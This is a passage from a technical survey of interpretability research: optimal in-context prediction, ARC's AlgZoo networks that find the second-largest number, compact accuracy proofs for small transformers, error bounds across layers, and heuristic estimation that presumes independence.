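The best prediction depends on the prior, which is the distribution from which the researchers draw the chains. Under their independent prior, each context gets its own probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. With its parameter α equal to 1, all such lists are equally likely. If the current context has occurred N times and token m followed it N(m) times, the best prediction for a vocabulary of V tokens is

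(N(m) + α) / (N + αV)

With α = 1 and five tokens, a token that followed two of three earlier occurrences gets a probability of 3/8, and a token that never followed gets 1/8. If β becomes very large and κ grows with it in the right proportion, the hand-built network gives exactly these probabilities.

Without the beginning marker, the network relies on partial matches. D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the best β. For sequences of 64 tokens, it gives weights of 59 to a full match, 7.7 to a half match and 1 to no match. For 1,024 tokens, the first two weights rise to about 7,200 and 85, so the network moves towards strict counting with more evidence. With β set by this formula, the network came close to the best possible prediction, and trained networks behaved similarly.

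Under the hierarchical prior, contexts that end in the same token tend to have similar continuations, so evidence about "a b" is also evidence about "c b". The best prediction then has no simple closed form. D'Angelo and colleagues trained only β₁ and β₂ and fixed the rest of their construction. On chains with k = 2 and five tokens, this network predicted about as well as both a network of the same design with all its weights trained and a standard two-layer transformer with MLP layers. All three predicted better than the formula above for every fixed α the researchers tried.

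The trained networks also had the predicted copying heads and gave weight to partial matches. In the networks with the hand-built design, β₁ was larger than β₂, so the most recent token mattered more, as expected from the prior. The agreement shows that two numbers capture most of what training achieved, but the comparison did not include the best possible predictor for this prior, so it cannot establish whether any of the networks was optimal. No one has proved which values of β are best under either prior.

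Symmetry explains the form of the construction but not the difference between the priors. Under both priors, relabelling the tokens leaves the distribution of sequences unchanged, even though an individual chain is usually asymmetric. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that if the copying heads are fixed and the other weights start symmetric, gradient flow preserves this symmetry. The second layer can then only test whether two tokens are equal. With five tokens, the block of 25 weights that compares them reduces to a single number, because anything else symmetry allows cancels in the softmax.

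In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of argument to a broad class of tasks that involve finding patterns in a prompt. They prove that weights starting in a small, interpretable set of combinations stay there during training. They also find in experiments, but do not prove, that other starting weights move towards this set.

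The hierarchical prior has the same symmetry, but its best prediction has no closed form. An independent prior that favours some tokens lacks this symmetry, yet its best prediction is still exact, with a different α for each token. The exact solution here depends on the contexts being independent, which makes each one a separate small problem. The model of word attributes also splits into separate problems without needing a symmetry group.

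### Sources nobody can write down

The source determines the best prediction, but different algorithms can come close to it. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave 12 pretrained language models sequences from 75 HMMs, and no standard prediction method matched the models' behaviour on all of them. The result was much clearer for a one-layer transformer trained on a single three-state HMM, whose output weights almost equalled those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. That predictor had to be fitted by computer, so even here knowing the source did not give a closed form for the weights.

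Belief states appear in large models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with 20,000-token sequences from 40 HMMs. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and changing the activations to represent another belief moved the predictions towards those the new belief implied. But the beliefs contain the next-token probabilities, which alone could explain the change in predictions. The researchers also chose the HMMs partly because the models predict them well.

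The obvious objection is that nobody can write down the source of natural text. Jerpelea (2026) remarks in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* that if we could, we would not need language models. A source does exist in principle, because an HMM with infinitely many states can describe any random process, as Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) point out in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. For example, every possible beginning of a text could be its own state, but then the belief would be the text so far, and the description would compress nothing.

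Text would be more manageable if its source consisted of many small, independent parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent processes whose outputs were combined into a single token. Tracking all combinations of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes 10, and the networks' activations settled at about 10 dimensions. When the researchers made the processes slightly dependent, the networks still learned the separate representation first, although it made their predictions worse. For natural text, someone would still have to identify these parts.

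Jerpelea adds one known part to otherwise ordinary text. Google's Gemma 2 2B generated 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, slightly altered its activations at each token. A model with 110 million parameters, trained only on these documents, learned to track the variable. A linear probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the observer. A control model trained on text whose hidden variable jumped between states at random reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the score came from recognising the states rather than from learning how they follow one another.

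The average activations for the eight states also contained a circle in the right order, accounting for 38% of the variance between them. The ring has the same symmetry as an eight-hour clock, so this experiment does not separate the effect of knowing the source from the effect of its symmetry either. Computing the ideal beliefs required Gemma's own probabilities for every token under each of the eight states, so even in this experiment a language model had to supply the part of the source that nobody can write down.

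## Small networks that find the second-largest number

In most of the examples so far, researchers chose a task or a network partly because they could do the algebra. ARC's AlgZoo, published in January 2026, is a harder test. It contains trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, which perform simple tasks on lists. The family that ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number. For the list 0.4, −1.3, 0.9, the answer is the first position, which holds 0.4. The task requires ranking numbers by size and involves no clock arithmetic. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights, but it has not managed this for one with 432.

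### Three matrices and many linear pieces

These networks are recurrent, meaning that they read the numbers x₀, x₁, … one at a time and update the same d hidden neurons after each one. The hidden state h starts at zero and follows

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_rec hₜ + W_in xₜ)

After the last of the n numbers, the output matrix gives one logit for each position:

logits = W_out hₙ

W_in has one weight per neuron, W_rec has d² weights that connect the neurons to each other, and W_out has nd weights. ARC measures accuracy on lists of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

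| Weights | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | On-off patterns, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 8 |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 512 |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | about 4 × 10⁴³ |

The last column gives the number of on/off patterns the ReLU neurons can have while the network reads a list. The sign of the first number determines which neurons are on after the first step, so that step has only two possible patterns. Each later step has up to 2ᵈ. Once the full pattern is fixed, every step is linear, so each full pattern that occurs corresponds to a region of inputs where the logits are a linear function of the numbers.

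### Ten weights and six regions

ARC first rescaled the neurons, which leaves the output unchanged, to make the two entries of W_in equal to 1 and −1. The recurrent matrix of the trained network then has the form

W_rec = [−a, b; c, −e]

where a and e lie between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1. With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The network's choice depends on the second logit minus the first, which is

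Δ = Q · (neuron 2) − P · (neuron 1)

for two positive numbers P and Q that come from W_out. Δ should be positive when x₀ is larger than x₁ and negative when it is smaller.

Suppose x₀ is positive. After the first step, neuron 1 holds x₀ and neuron 2 holds 0. After the second step,

neuron 1 = ReLU(x₁ − ax₀)

neuron 2 = ReLU(cx₀ − x₁)

If x₁ is below ax₀, only neuron 2 is on. Δ is then positive, which is correct because x₁ is smaller than x₀. If x₁ is above cx₀, only neuron 1 is on and Δ is negative, which is also correct. Between these values both neurons are on, and

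Δ = (aP + cQ)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁

This has the right sign throughout only if the two coefficients are equal. A negative x₀ gives three more regions and a similar condition, so a network of this form is perfect exactly when

aP + cQ = P + Q

bP + eQ = P + Q

The simplest solution sets a, b, c and e to 1, which works for any P and Q. ARC used it with P = Q = 2 to build a network by hand that has 100% accuracy. Less tidy values, such as a = 0.8, b = 1.2, c = 1.4, e = 0.6, P = 2 and Q = 1, also satisfy both equations. Given the numbers 1 and 1.1, both neurons of this second network end at 0.3, so Δ = 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and the network correctly picks the first position.

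In the trained network, the coefficients in the two middle regions agree to within about one part in 2,048. The boundary between the two answers is therefore a pair of half-lines, each about 1/4,096 of a radian from the line x₀ = x₁. Pairs of Gaussian numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the total angle of the two wedges between the half-lines and that line, divided by 2π. This gives 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get this close.

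ARC's surprise count of about 40 bits for this network breaks down as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each entry of W_rec is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the two middle regions, 11 bits each | 22 |

The count could be slightly lower. For example, when only neuron 2 is on and x₀ is positive, the coefficients are cQ and Q, so c > 1 already determines which is larger. The same is true in the other outer regions, which would reduce the total to about 36 bits. With either count, more than half of the surprise comes from the two near-equalities. Training was probably needed to produce those, which is why ARC considers the explanation complete.

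### Symmetry in 32 weights

Checking regions one by one soon takes too much compute, because their number can grow exponentially with the length of the list. At 32 bits each, the 432 weights in the largest network take 13,824 bits to store. With more than 13,824 regions, an explanation that used one bit per region would be longer than the weights, and would contain more surprise than training could have put into them. It would also need more compute than sampling, which does not have to visit every region.

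The 32-weight network has too many regions for ARC to accept a pure region-by-region check as an explanation. ARC therefore looked for approximate symmetries in the weights, so that one check could cover several regions. In the perfect hand-built network for two numbers, for example, changing the sign of both inputs has the same effect as swapping the two neurons, so checking the three regions with positive x₀ also covers the other three. In a trained network such a symmetry holds only roughly, and using it introduces an error into the estimate.

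ARC obtained two estimates of the 32-weight network's accuracy, which relied on different symmetries and required different amounts of compute. It roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, but is less sure that it fully understands this network than the ten-weight one. The analysis also led to a hand-built network with an accuracy of 99.99%, compared with 98.5% for the trained network.

### Running maxima in 432 weights

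With 16 neurons and ten numbers, ARC stopped counting regions and looked for neurons with a recognisable job. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 (ARC numbers them from 0) receive almost nothing from the other neurons. Rounding their weights to whole numbers gives

neuron 2 at t + 1 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 at t + 1 = ReLU(xₜ − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

where the right-hand sides use the values at time t. Let Rₜ be the largest of 0 and the first t numbers. The two neurons together always hold this running maximum, and the proof is by induction. At the start, both neurons and R₀ are zero. Now suppose that the neurons add up to Rₜ at time t. Neuron 2 then becomes Rₜ, because Rₜ is never negative. Neuron 4 becomes ReLU(xₜ − Rₜ), which is the amount by which the new number exceeds the old maximum, or Rₜ₊₁ − Rₜ. The new sum is Rₜ₊₁, as required.

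So neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step ago and neuron 4 holds the latest increase:

| Number just read | 0.5 | −1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Sum (running maximum) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 subtracts the new number from the running maximum, giving ReLU(Rₜ − xₜ), which equals Rₜ₊₁ − xₜ. Neuron 6 does the same with neuron 2 alone. Since neuron 2 is one step behind, neuron 6's value is the maximum of everything except the previous number, minus the new number. Neuron 1 combines the other four neurons and leaves out the number two steps back.

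These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. In that case the maximum drops to the second-largest number, or to zero if the second-largest is negative. ARC's 99% accurate hand-built network computes all ten leave-one-out maxima.

The hand-built network shows that leave-one-out maxima are a good way to do the task, but it is not a model of the trained network. It has 22 neurons instead of 16, and it gives a wrong answer about once in 100 lists, while the trained network does so about once in 21. Using the hand-built network's accuracy as an estimate of the trained network's would give an error of 3.7 percentage points. An estimate from running the trained network on 33 random lists would typically be as accurate.

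Most of the remaining 11 neurons in the trained network have strong connections to many others, so the method that worked for the first five does not extend to them. Even for those five, ARC did not track the errors from rounding the weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that the four recurrent weights of neurons 2 and 4 were 0.98 in size instead of 1. Each step would then shrink the stored maximum by 2%. If the first number in the list were by far the largest, the stored value would end at 83% of it. A real explanation would have to include how often such drift changes the answer.

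### Replies to ARC's challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as sampling does with the same compute. An estimate for one network could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different random starts would be a better test but would take more compute. ARC supplies five such networks.

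One run of the network takes 2,880 multiplications, and 100 runs give a typical error of about 2.1 percentage points. To match that on the same small budget of 288,000 multiplications, another method would only have to come within about two points on average. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Two readers published analyses in the comments on the LessWrong copy of ARC's post. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The recurrent input to each of them is close to

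a(δ) · M + b(δ) · max(S, 0)

where M and S are the largest and second-largest numbers so far, δ is the time since M appeared, and each neuron has its own functions a and b. The fit is very good overall (R² = 0.992), but it drops to about 0.95 on some subsets of the data. ARC's idealised neurons have the same form. For neuron 6, the recurrent input is S if the latest number is the largest, and M otherwise. The commenter added neuron 8 to the list but had only a partial account of how the weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

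The second analysis, by Martin Keane, covered the network as a whole. Disabling almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy, so the 11 unexplained neurons cannot be ignored. Keane found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads more numbers, and that W_out converts the angle along the spiral into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does.

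Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane replied with a partial method. After a large input, the neurons go through a fairly stable sequence of on-off patterns. With that sequence fixed, the remaining steps multiply out into one matrix for each pair of positions that the largest and second-largest numbers can occupy. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, three singular values of the resulting map to the logits account for 94% to 98% of their variance. In the opposite order, one singular value accounts for 87% to 93%.

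This method treats the other eight numbers as zero, which makes the algebra manageable. But Keane had found that setting those numbers to zero raises the network's accuracy to 100%, so the simplification removes the errors that an accuracy estimate has to predict. Guessing 100% for the real network is about as accurate as running it on 20 random lists. Keane was unsure whether the method met the terms of the challenge, and the discussion produced no estimate competitive with sampling.

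Two analyses by volunteers are weak evidence that the problem is very hard. Far more work went into a related contest, which Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) describe in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. It offered at least $100,000 for better estimates of the average output of networks with random weights. One of its 311 entrants, jamesrahenry, reports in *predicting a network without running* that AI agents ran most of the experiments behind nearly all the late write-ups, with people directing and checking them. Agents could be used the same way on AlgZoo, but methods for random weights may not carry over. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

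### Symmetry, size or a strict standard

The task has many symmetries. Reordering the ten numbers reorders the possible answers in the same way, which gives 10!, or about 3.6 million, relabellings that leave the task unchanged. Adding the same constant to every number also leaves the answer unchanged. But a recurrent network passes the first number through nine more ReLU steps than the last, so its weights need not reflect the symmetry under reordering.

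One symmetry does disappear as the list gets longer. The second-largest of three numbers is the middle one, and it stays in the middle if all three change sign. With two numbers, changing both signs makes the other number the second-largest. With ten, changing all the signs makes the second-largest number the second-smallest, and finding that is a different task. The two networks that ARC understands best therefore perform tasks with a symmetry that the third network's task lacks. They are also far smaller and take fewer steps, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference matters. A known symmetry also doesn't guarantee success, since the unified account of networks trained on S₅ covered only about half of them.

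The number of weights is a poor explanation by itself. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) estimated the accuracy of an attention-only transformer that finds the largest of ten different whole numbers between 1 and 64. The sizes of its matrices imply that it has 8,512 weights, about 20 times as many as the AlgZoo network. Wu calculated tables like the QK and OV circuits, tracked the distribution of each intermediate quantity with ten representative values, and treated several of these quantities as independent. Wu estimated that the network gives the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990.

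The method was less accurate on 100 copies of the network with noise added to the weights, where its estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Sampling would need at most 400 random inputs to get an error that small, because a probability lies between 0 and 1. The result therefore doesn't prove that the method beats sampling, but the method does give a usable estimate for a much larger network. Wu's transformer has one attention layer and no ReLU neurons, whereas the AlgZoo network passes its state through ten consecutive ReLU steps, and any error in one step carries into the next.

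Those repeated steps also prevent the separation that made other networks solvable. Fixing an on-off pattern means multiplying W_rec by a mask that sets some neurons to zero, and the mask changes from step to step. Such masks generally do not commute with a dense W_rec, so no single set of modes works for every pattern. The gated networks of Jarvis and colleagues avoided this because a few groups of neurons switched together. Keane's method needs a separate matrix for each of 90 pairs of positions, even with eight of the ten numbers set to zero.

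ARC's standard is unusual because it requires a number. Someone could know what every neuron in the hand-built network does and still be unable to calculate that it succeeds 99% of the time, because that requires adding up its behaviour over all lists of ten Gaussian numbers. ARC accepts that this makes its aim different from that of ordinary interpretability. Full understanding, as surprise accounting defines it, is an even stricter standard. Wu had not done the count for the transformer but strongly suspected that the argument would exceed its allowance.

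However, the existing explanations of the 432-weight network would be inadequate even under a looser standard. They describe how it finds the right answer, but none explains why it fails on one list in 21. Keane's experiment suggests that the smaller numbers cause those failures, probably by disturbing neurons whose roles nobody has yet identified. Repeated ReLU steps and dense connections are therefore a more likely obstacle than the lack of a task symmetry or the strictness of the test.

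In June 2026, Michael Winer of ARC described a plan to get past this obstacle by monitoring training, detecting structure as it enters the weights, and passing that information to an automatic estimator. ARC does not expect studying finished networks neuron by neuron to work. For the AlgZoo network, this method of monitoring training could record when each connection formed and how much it reduced the loss, including the connections among the 11 neurons that look tangled after training.

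## Accuracy guarantees from partial understanding

Nobody can yet fully explain AlgZoo's 432-weight network, but even a partial explanation can support an accuracy guarantee. Researchers often test an explanation by replacing the unexplained parts of a network with zeros or averages and checking that the network still works. To prove a lower bound on accuracy, Gross and colleagues instead give those parts the worst values they could have, which they call "pessimal ablation". If the right answer still scores highest for an input, it must also score highest in the real network, because the real values cannot be worse.

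### Four numbers and one attention head

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from a different random start, to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP layer. The sizes of its matrices imply 8,320 weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

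The QK circuit is a 64 × 64 table of attention scores. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and its second is only 13, so the table is close to rank one and a single mode describes nearly all of it. In this mode, the score hardly depends on the last number in the list, where the network produces its output. The score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the number attended to, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the one below it. The OV circuit then copies the attended number to the output, and full attention to a number raises its logit about 22 above the average of the others. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

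We can use these averages to tell which lists are difficult. For 29, 29, 29, 30, the largest number gets 3.4 parts of the attention and the three 29s get 3 parts in total, so 30 gets 53%. Its logit leads by about 0.07 × 22, or 1.5. The direct path from the last number to the output has entries of about 2.5, which is enough to reverse this lead. If the three smaller numbers are 28 instead, 30 gets 80% of the attention and leads by about 13.

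### Fewer cases to check

The simplest proof runs the network on every list. To shorten it, Gross and colleagues use the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the list 5, 9, 40, 12 and one particular wrong answer. Ignoring the effect of position, the network prefers 40 to the wrong answer if

F(40) + F(12) + F(5) + F(9) < 0

where F(t) is the exponentiated attention score of t times the wrong answer's lead over 40 when the network attends only to t. That lead includes the direct path from the last number, 12. Now suppose that the network gets both 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12 right. Then F(40) + F(12) + 2F(5) and F(40) + F(12) + 2F(9) are both negative. Their average is the sum above, so the network must also get the original list right.

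The proof therefore only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other, at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations. Reordering the list doesn't change the task, but the trained networks are only approximately insensitive to order, so the proof assumes the worst order for each combination. This "cubic" proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. Its advantage over checking every list grows with the length of the list. With 20 numbers instead of four, there would be about 10³⁶ lists to check, but the cubic proof would take only about 25 times as long.

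Shorter proofs cannot check every combination of three numbers, so they must rely on more knowledge of the mechanism. Because larger numbers receive more attention, a proof can group together all numbers that are at least some gap below the largest. It then assumes that the other numbers in the list draw as much attention, and push the logits as far in the wrong direction, as any member of the group could. This reduces the cases to pairs of numbers, but the assumed list may combine the worst properties of several different numbers. The resulting accuracy bound is 70.2%. A proof that certified only lists whose largest number leads by at least six would give about the same figure.

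Taking the worst case of each part of a network separately can also weaken the bound. Suppose one part contributes y to a logit and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but a proof that minimizes each part separately uses y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, and gets −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimum. Without this step, the bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, with about the same number of operations.

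They tried 102 proof strategies in total: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 shorter ones. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a low-rank QK circuit | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| The same, without multiplying out the QK error | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

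The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation has the right structure. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ numbers. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer numbers unexplained, which supports the idea that a short proof requires understanding.

The low-rank approximation saves no operations on a network this small. It would help with a larger vocabulary, but every proof in the table still requires multiplying out the OV circuit. Gross and colleagues know that this circuit copies, but they do not know how its smaller matrices combine to do so, and they found no computationally efficient way to bound it.

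### How small errors become large bounds

The QK circuit is a product of four matrices: the embedding, query and key matrices, and the embedding again. A proof can save time by approximating each matrix and bounding the error in the product instead of calculating that error exactly. Gross and colleagues call the remaining errors structureless because they look like random noise.

For example, suppose that each leftover matrix is 100 × 100 and that its entries are 0.1 or −0.1 at random. An entry in the product of two such matrices is a sum of 100 terms, each 0.01 or −0.01. The terms mostly cancel, which leaves a typical size of 0.1, but they would add up to 1 if they all had the same sign. More matrices leave the typical size unchanged and multiply the worst case by 10 each time:

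| Matrices multiplied | Typical entry | Largest possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 100 |

A proof that knows only the size of the entries has to allow for the last column. The real networks show the same effect. In one of them, the leftover part of the QK circuit changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. On this scale, neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the error is harmless. Cheaper calculations give much weaker bounds on the same error:

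| Method | Bound on the error | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some of them | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply their largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Carry the worst case from matrix to matrix | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the root-sum-of-squares of their entries | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 97, the proof cannot rule out that the network attends more to 26 than to 39. Using this method on the QK circuit lowers the average proven accuracy from 67.5% to 31.6%, although the networks and the explanation are the same.

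A weak bound therefore doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is poor. The bounds do partly reflect its quality, since networks whose QK circuits were closer to rank one tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. For the simplest class of proofs, the ratio of the first two singular values accounted for 41% of the variation.

### Activation functions and depth

In the largest-number network, multiplying out the matrices gives the error of 1.85 with little computation. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross explains that this method fails in most networks because an activation function between two matrices prevents them from merging into one. A proof then has to consider how the activation function responds to different inputs, which can require as much work as running the network on every input.

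Depth makes the problem worse. If a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most K, then

error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in this layer

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this rule to bound the error of an explanation that covers every layer. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound is 0.4 after four layers and more than 2,600 after twelve. The true error could stay small, but showing this requires information about the errors' directions as well as their sizes.

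This growth can happen in a network that otherwise works normally. In *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, Zamir (2026) starts with any ReLU network and adds neurons whose values are exactly zero when the computation is exact. Each hidden layer after the first multiplies these values by a constant, and the last layer adds them to the output. The new network computes the same function as the original. But with 20 layers and a factor of 2, an error of 0.001 in the first layer grows to about 262 by the last hidden layer, and a final weight of 0.15 is enough for it to change a logit by about 40. Small errors in every layer therefore do not guarantee a small error in the output, unless the proof also uses something about how that particular network carries errors forward.

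### Proofs for MLP layers

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to a ReLU MLP layer. Their transformer adds numbers modulo 59 with 512 hidden neurons, and its attention is fixed so that both inputs get equal weight. As in Gromov's formula with shared input weights, a neuron with input phase φ has an output phase close to 2φ. For one frequency k, let A = 2πk(m + n)/p and C = 2πkq/p. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their total would be proportional to an integral:

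∫ ReLU(cos(A/2 + φ)) · cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(A − C)

where φ runs over a full circle. The right-hand side is the familiar wave that peaks at the correct answer. A real network has finitely many neurons, and each contributes something like the area of one rectangle under the curve.

This interpretation gives a short proof of an upper bound on the error. Writing the ReLU as (z + |z|)/2 separates out a linear half, which is easy to handle. For the |z| half, the height of the curve changes by at most 2 per unit of φ, so the width and position of a rectangle limit its error. Adding up these limits takes one pass through the neurons, and the total holds for every pair of inputs. For the four frequencies in the main network, the proven upper bounds on relative error range from 48% to 70%, while the actual errors are between 3% and 5%. Much of the difference arises because rectangles that cover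 too much area partly compensate for neighbours that cover too little, and the researchers have no efficient way to account for this cancellation.

The proof concerns the MLP's output and does not by itself guarantee the network's accuracy. It also relies on every neuron having the same main frequency in its input and output weights, which happened in 100 of 151 training runs. The researchers calculated error bounds only for those 100 networks. Even for this task, with a known symmetry and an explicit integral, the worst-case bound was more than ten times the real error. Wu and colleagues' accuracy bounds for group multiplication also depended on how closely each trained network matched its explanation.

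### Proofs for language models

A person had to write each of these proofs for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a more automatic method based on a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations in all layers with one short list of active features. The proof would calculate how well the model would perform if this description were perfect, then bound the difference between the description and the real activations. It would still need to include the list of features for every text in the dataset, but it could avoid running every text through every layer.

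The saving depends on features not interacting. At each MLP neuron, the proof keeps only the feature with the largest effect and treats the rest as error. The researchers tested this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total size of the features' effects on a neuron. Penalizing interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in the error in reconstructing activations. Raising the share to 92% increased that error by a quarter.

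The penalty changes the description but not the language model, so it seems the model's activations can often be described with fewer interactions than an ordinary crosscoder uses. But the description was still inaccurate in places. Replacing the activations with the crosscoder's version preserved more than 90% of the first MLP layer's contribution to performance, but only 13% of the last one's. The bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. The paper also does not fully treat attention or layer normalisation.

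Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove error bounds for descriptions of individual layers of GPT-2. They check sparse autoencoders, which describe one layer's activations with a few active features, and transcoders, which do the same for an MLP layer's output. For each sentence, they construct a region of activations that contains the results of replacing words with synonyms. A verifier then proves a limit on how far the description can differ from the model anywhere in that region.

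The limits were looser in later layers. This may be partly because the verifier overestimates the mismatch, but direct searches also found larger mismatches there, so the descriptions themselves must be less accurate. Retraining the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 with the verifier's limit as part of its loss reduced that limit by about 90%. The verifiers cannot yet propagate a region through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build a new region at each layer from sampled activations. Each certificate therefore covers only one layer and small changes to one sentence.

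### Changing the network or the standard of proof

Gross described two ways to make worst-case proofs easier by changing the network. If the leftover weights do nothing useful, further training could push them towards zero. This would not work for weights that are noise in one calculation but useful in another, but training might arrange those systematically, so that proving they do not interfere would take little computation. Gross knows of no fundamental obstacle to scaling up such proofs. But the guarantee would apply to the retrained network, so it would be useful only if people used that network instead of the original.

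Another option is to relax the standard of proof. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise fails to build up, and they suggest replacing worst-case bounds with typical-case reasoning for this part of a network. In the interview, Filan proposed a simple way to do this by calculating a random sample of the entries in a matrix product and inferring how large the rest are likely to be. Gross thought this could work but had not tested it. One complication is that several paths through a network can share a matrix, so their errors may not be independent.

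Random sampling could miss a few large entries, and assuming that the weights are random could fail badly if someone had chosen them to cause harm. As a compromise, Gross prefers to prove what the structured parts of a network do and use sampling or probabilistic assumptions only for the rest. This would no longer give a guarantee, but it would avoid assuming that errors combine in the worst possible way, which they probably don't.

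## Estimates that treat the unexplained part as random

A worst-case proof must allow for all of a network's unexplained errors adding up in the same direction. An estimate can instead treat these errors as independent, so that they mostly cancel, and be revised if someone finds a link between them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes this way of reasoning in general terms. ARC's estimates for wide random networks rely on it and can beat sampling, but they do not yet extend to trained networks.

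### Independent until someone finds a link

For two quantities X and Y with no known connection, the presumption of independence is

average of XY ≈ (average of X) × (average of Y)

Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A whole number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/ln²x. Summing this over all x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

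But the two events are linked. If x is odd, then so is x + 2, so the chance that neither number is divisible by 2 is 1/2 instead of 1/4, which doubles the estimate. The chance that neither is divisible by 3 is 1/3 instead of 4/9, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Each larger prime adds a similar but smaller correction.

| Links taken into account | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
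| Factor 2 | 12,490 |
| Factors 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Factors 2, 3 and 5 | 8,780 |
| All prime factors | 8,250 |
| True count | 8,169 |

The second row is further from the truth than the first, even though the argument behind it is valid. Christiano and colleagues think this can happen with any method of this kind, however good. A new link can also overturn an estimate completely. For example, the same default predicts that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x, but one of the two is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

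A proof about twin primes has to rule out every further link, which is much harder than accounting for the known ones. Sampling would test some numbers and assume the rest behave similarly. The heuristic argument explains the count, and a critic can challenge it by pointing out a link it omits. Christiano and colleagues guess that they could find convincing arguments of this kind for more than 75% of the unsolved problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia. They warn that this figure is rough because nobody has a formal rule for rejecting spurious arguments.

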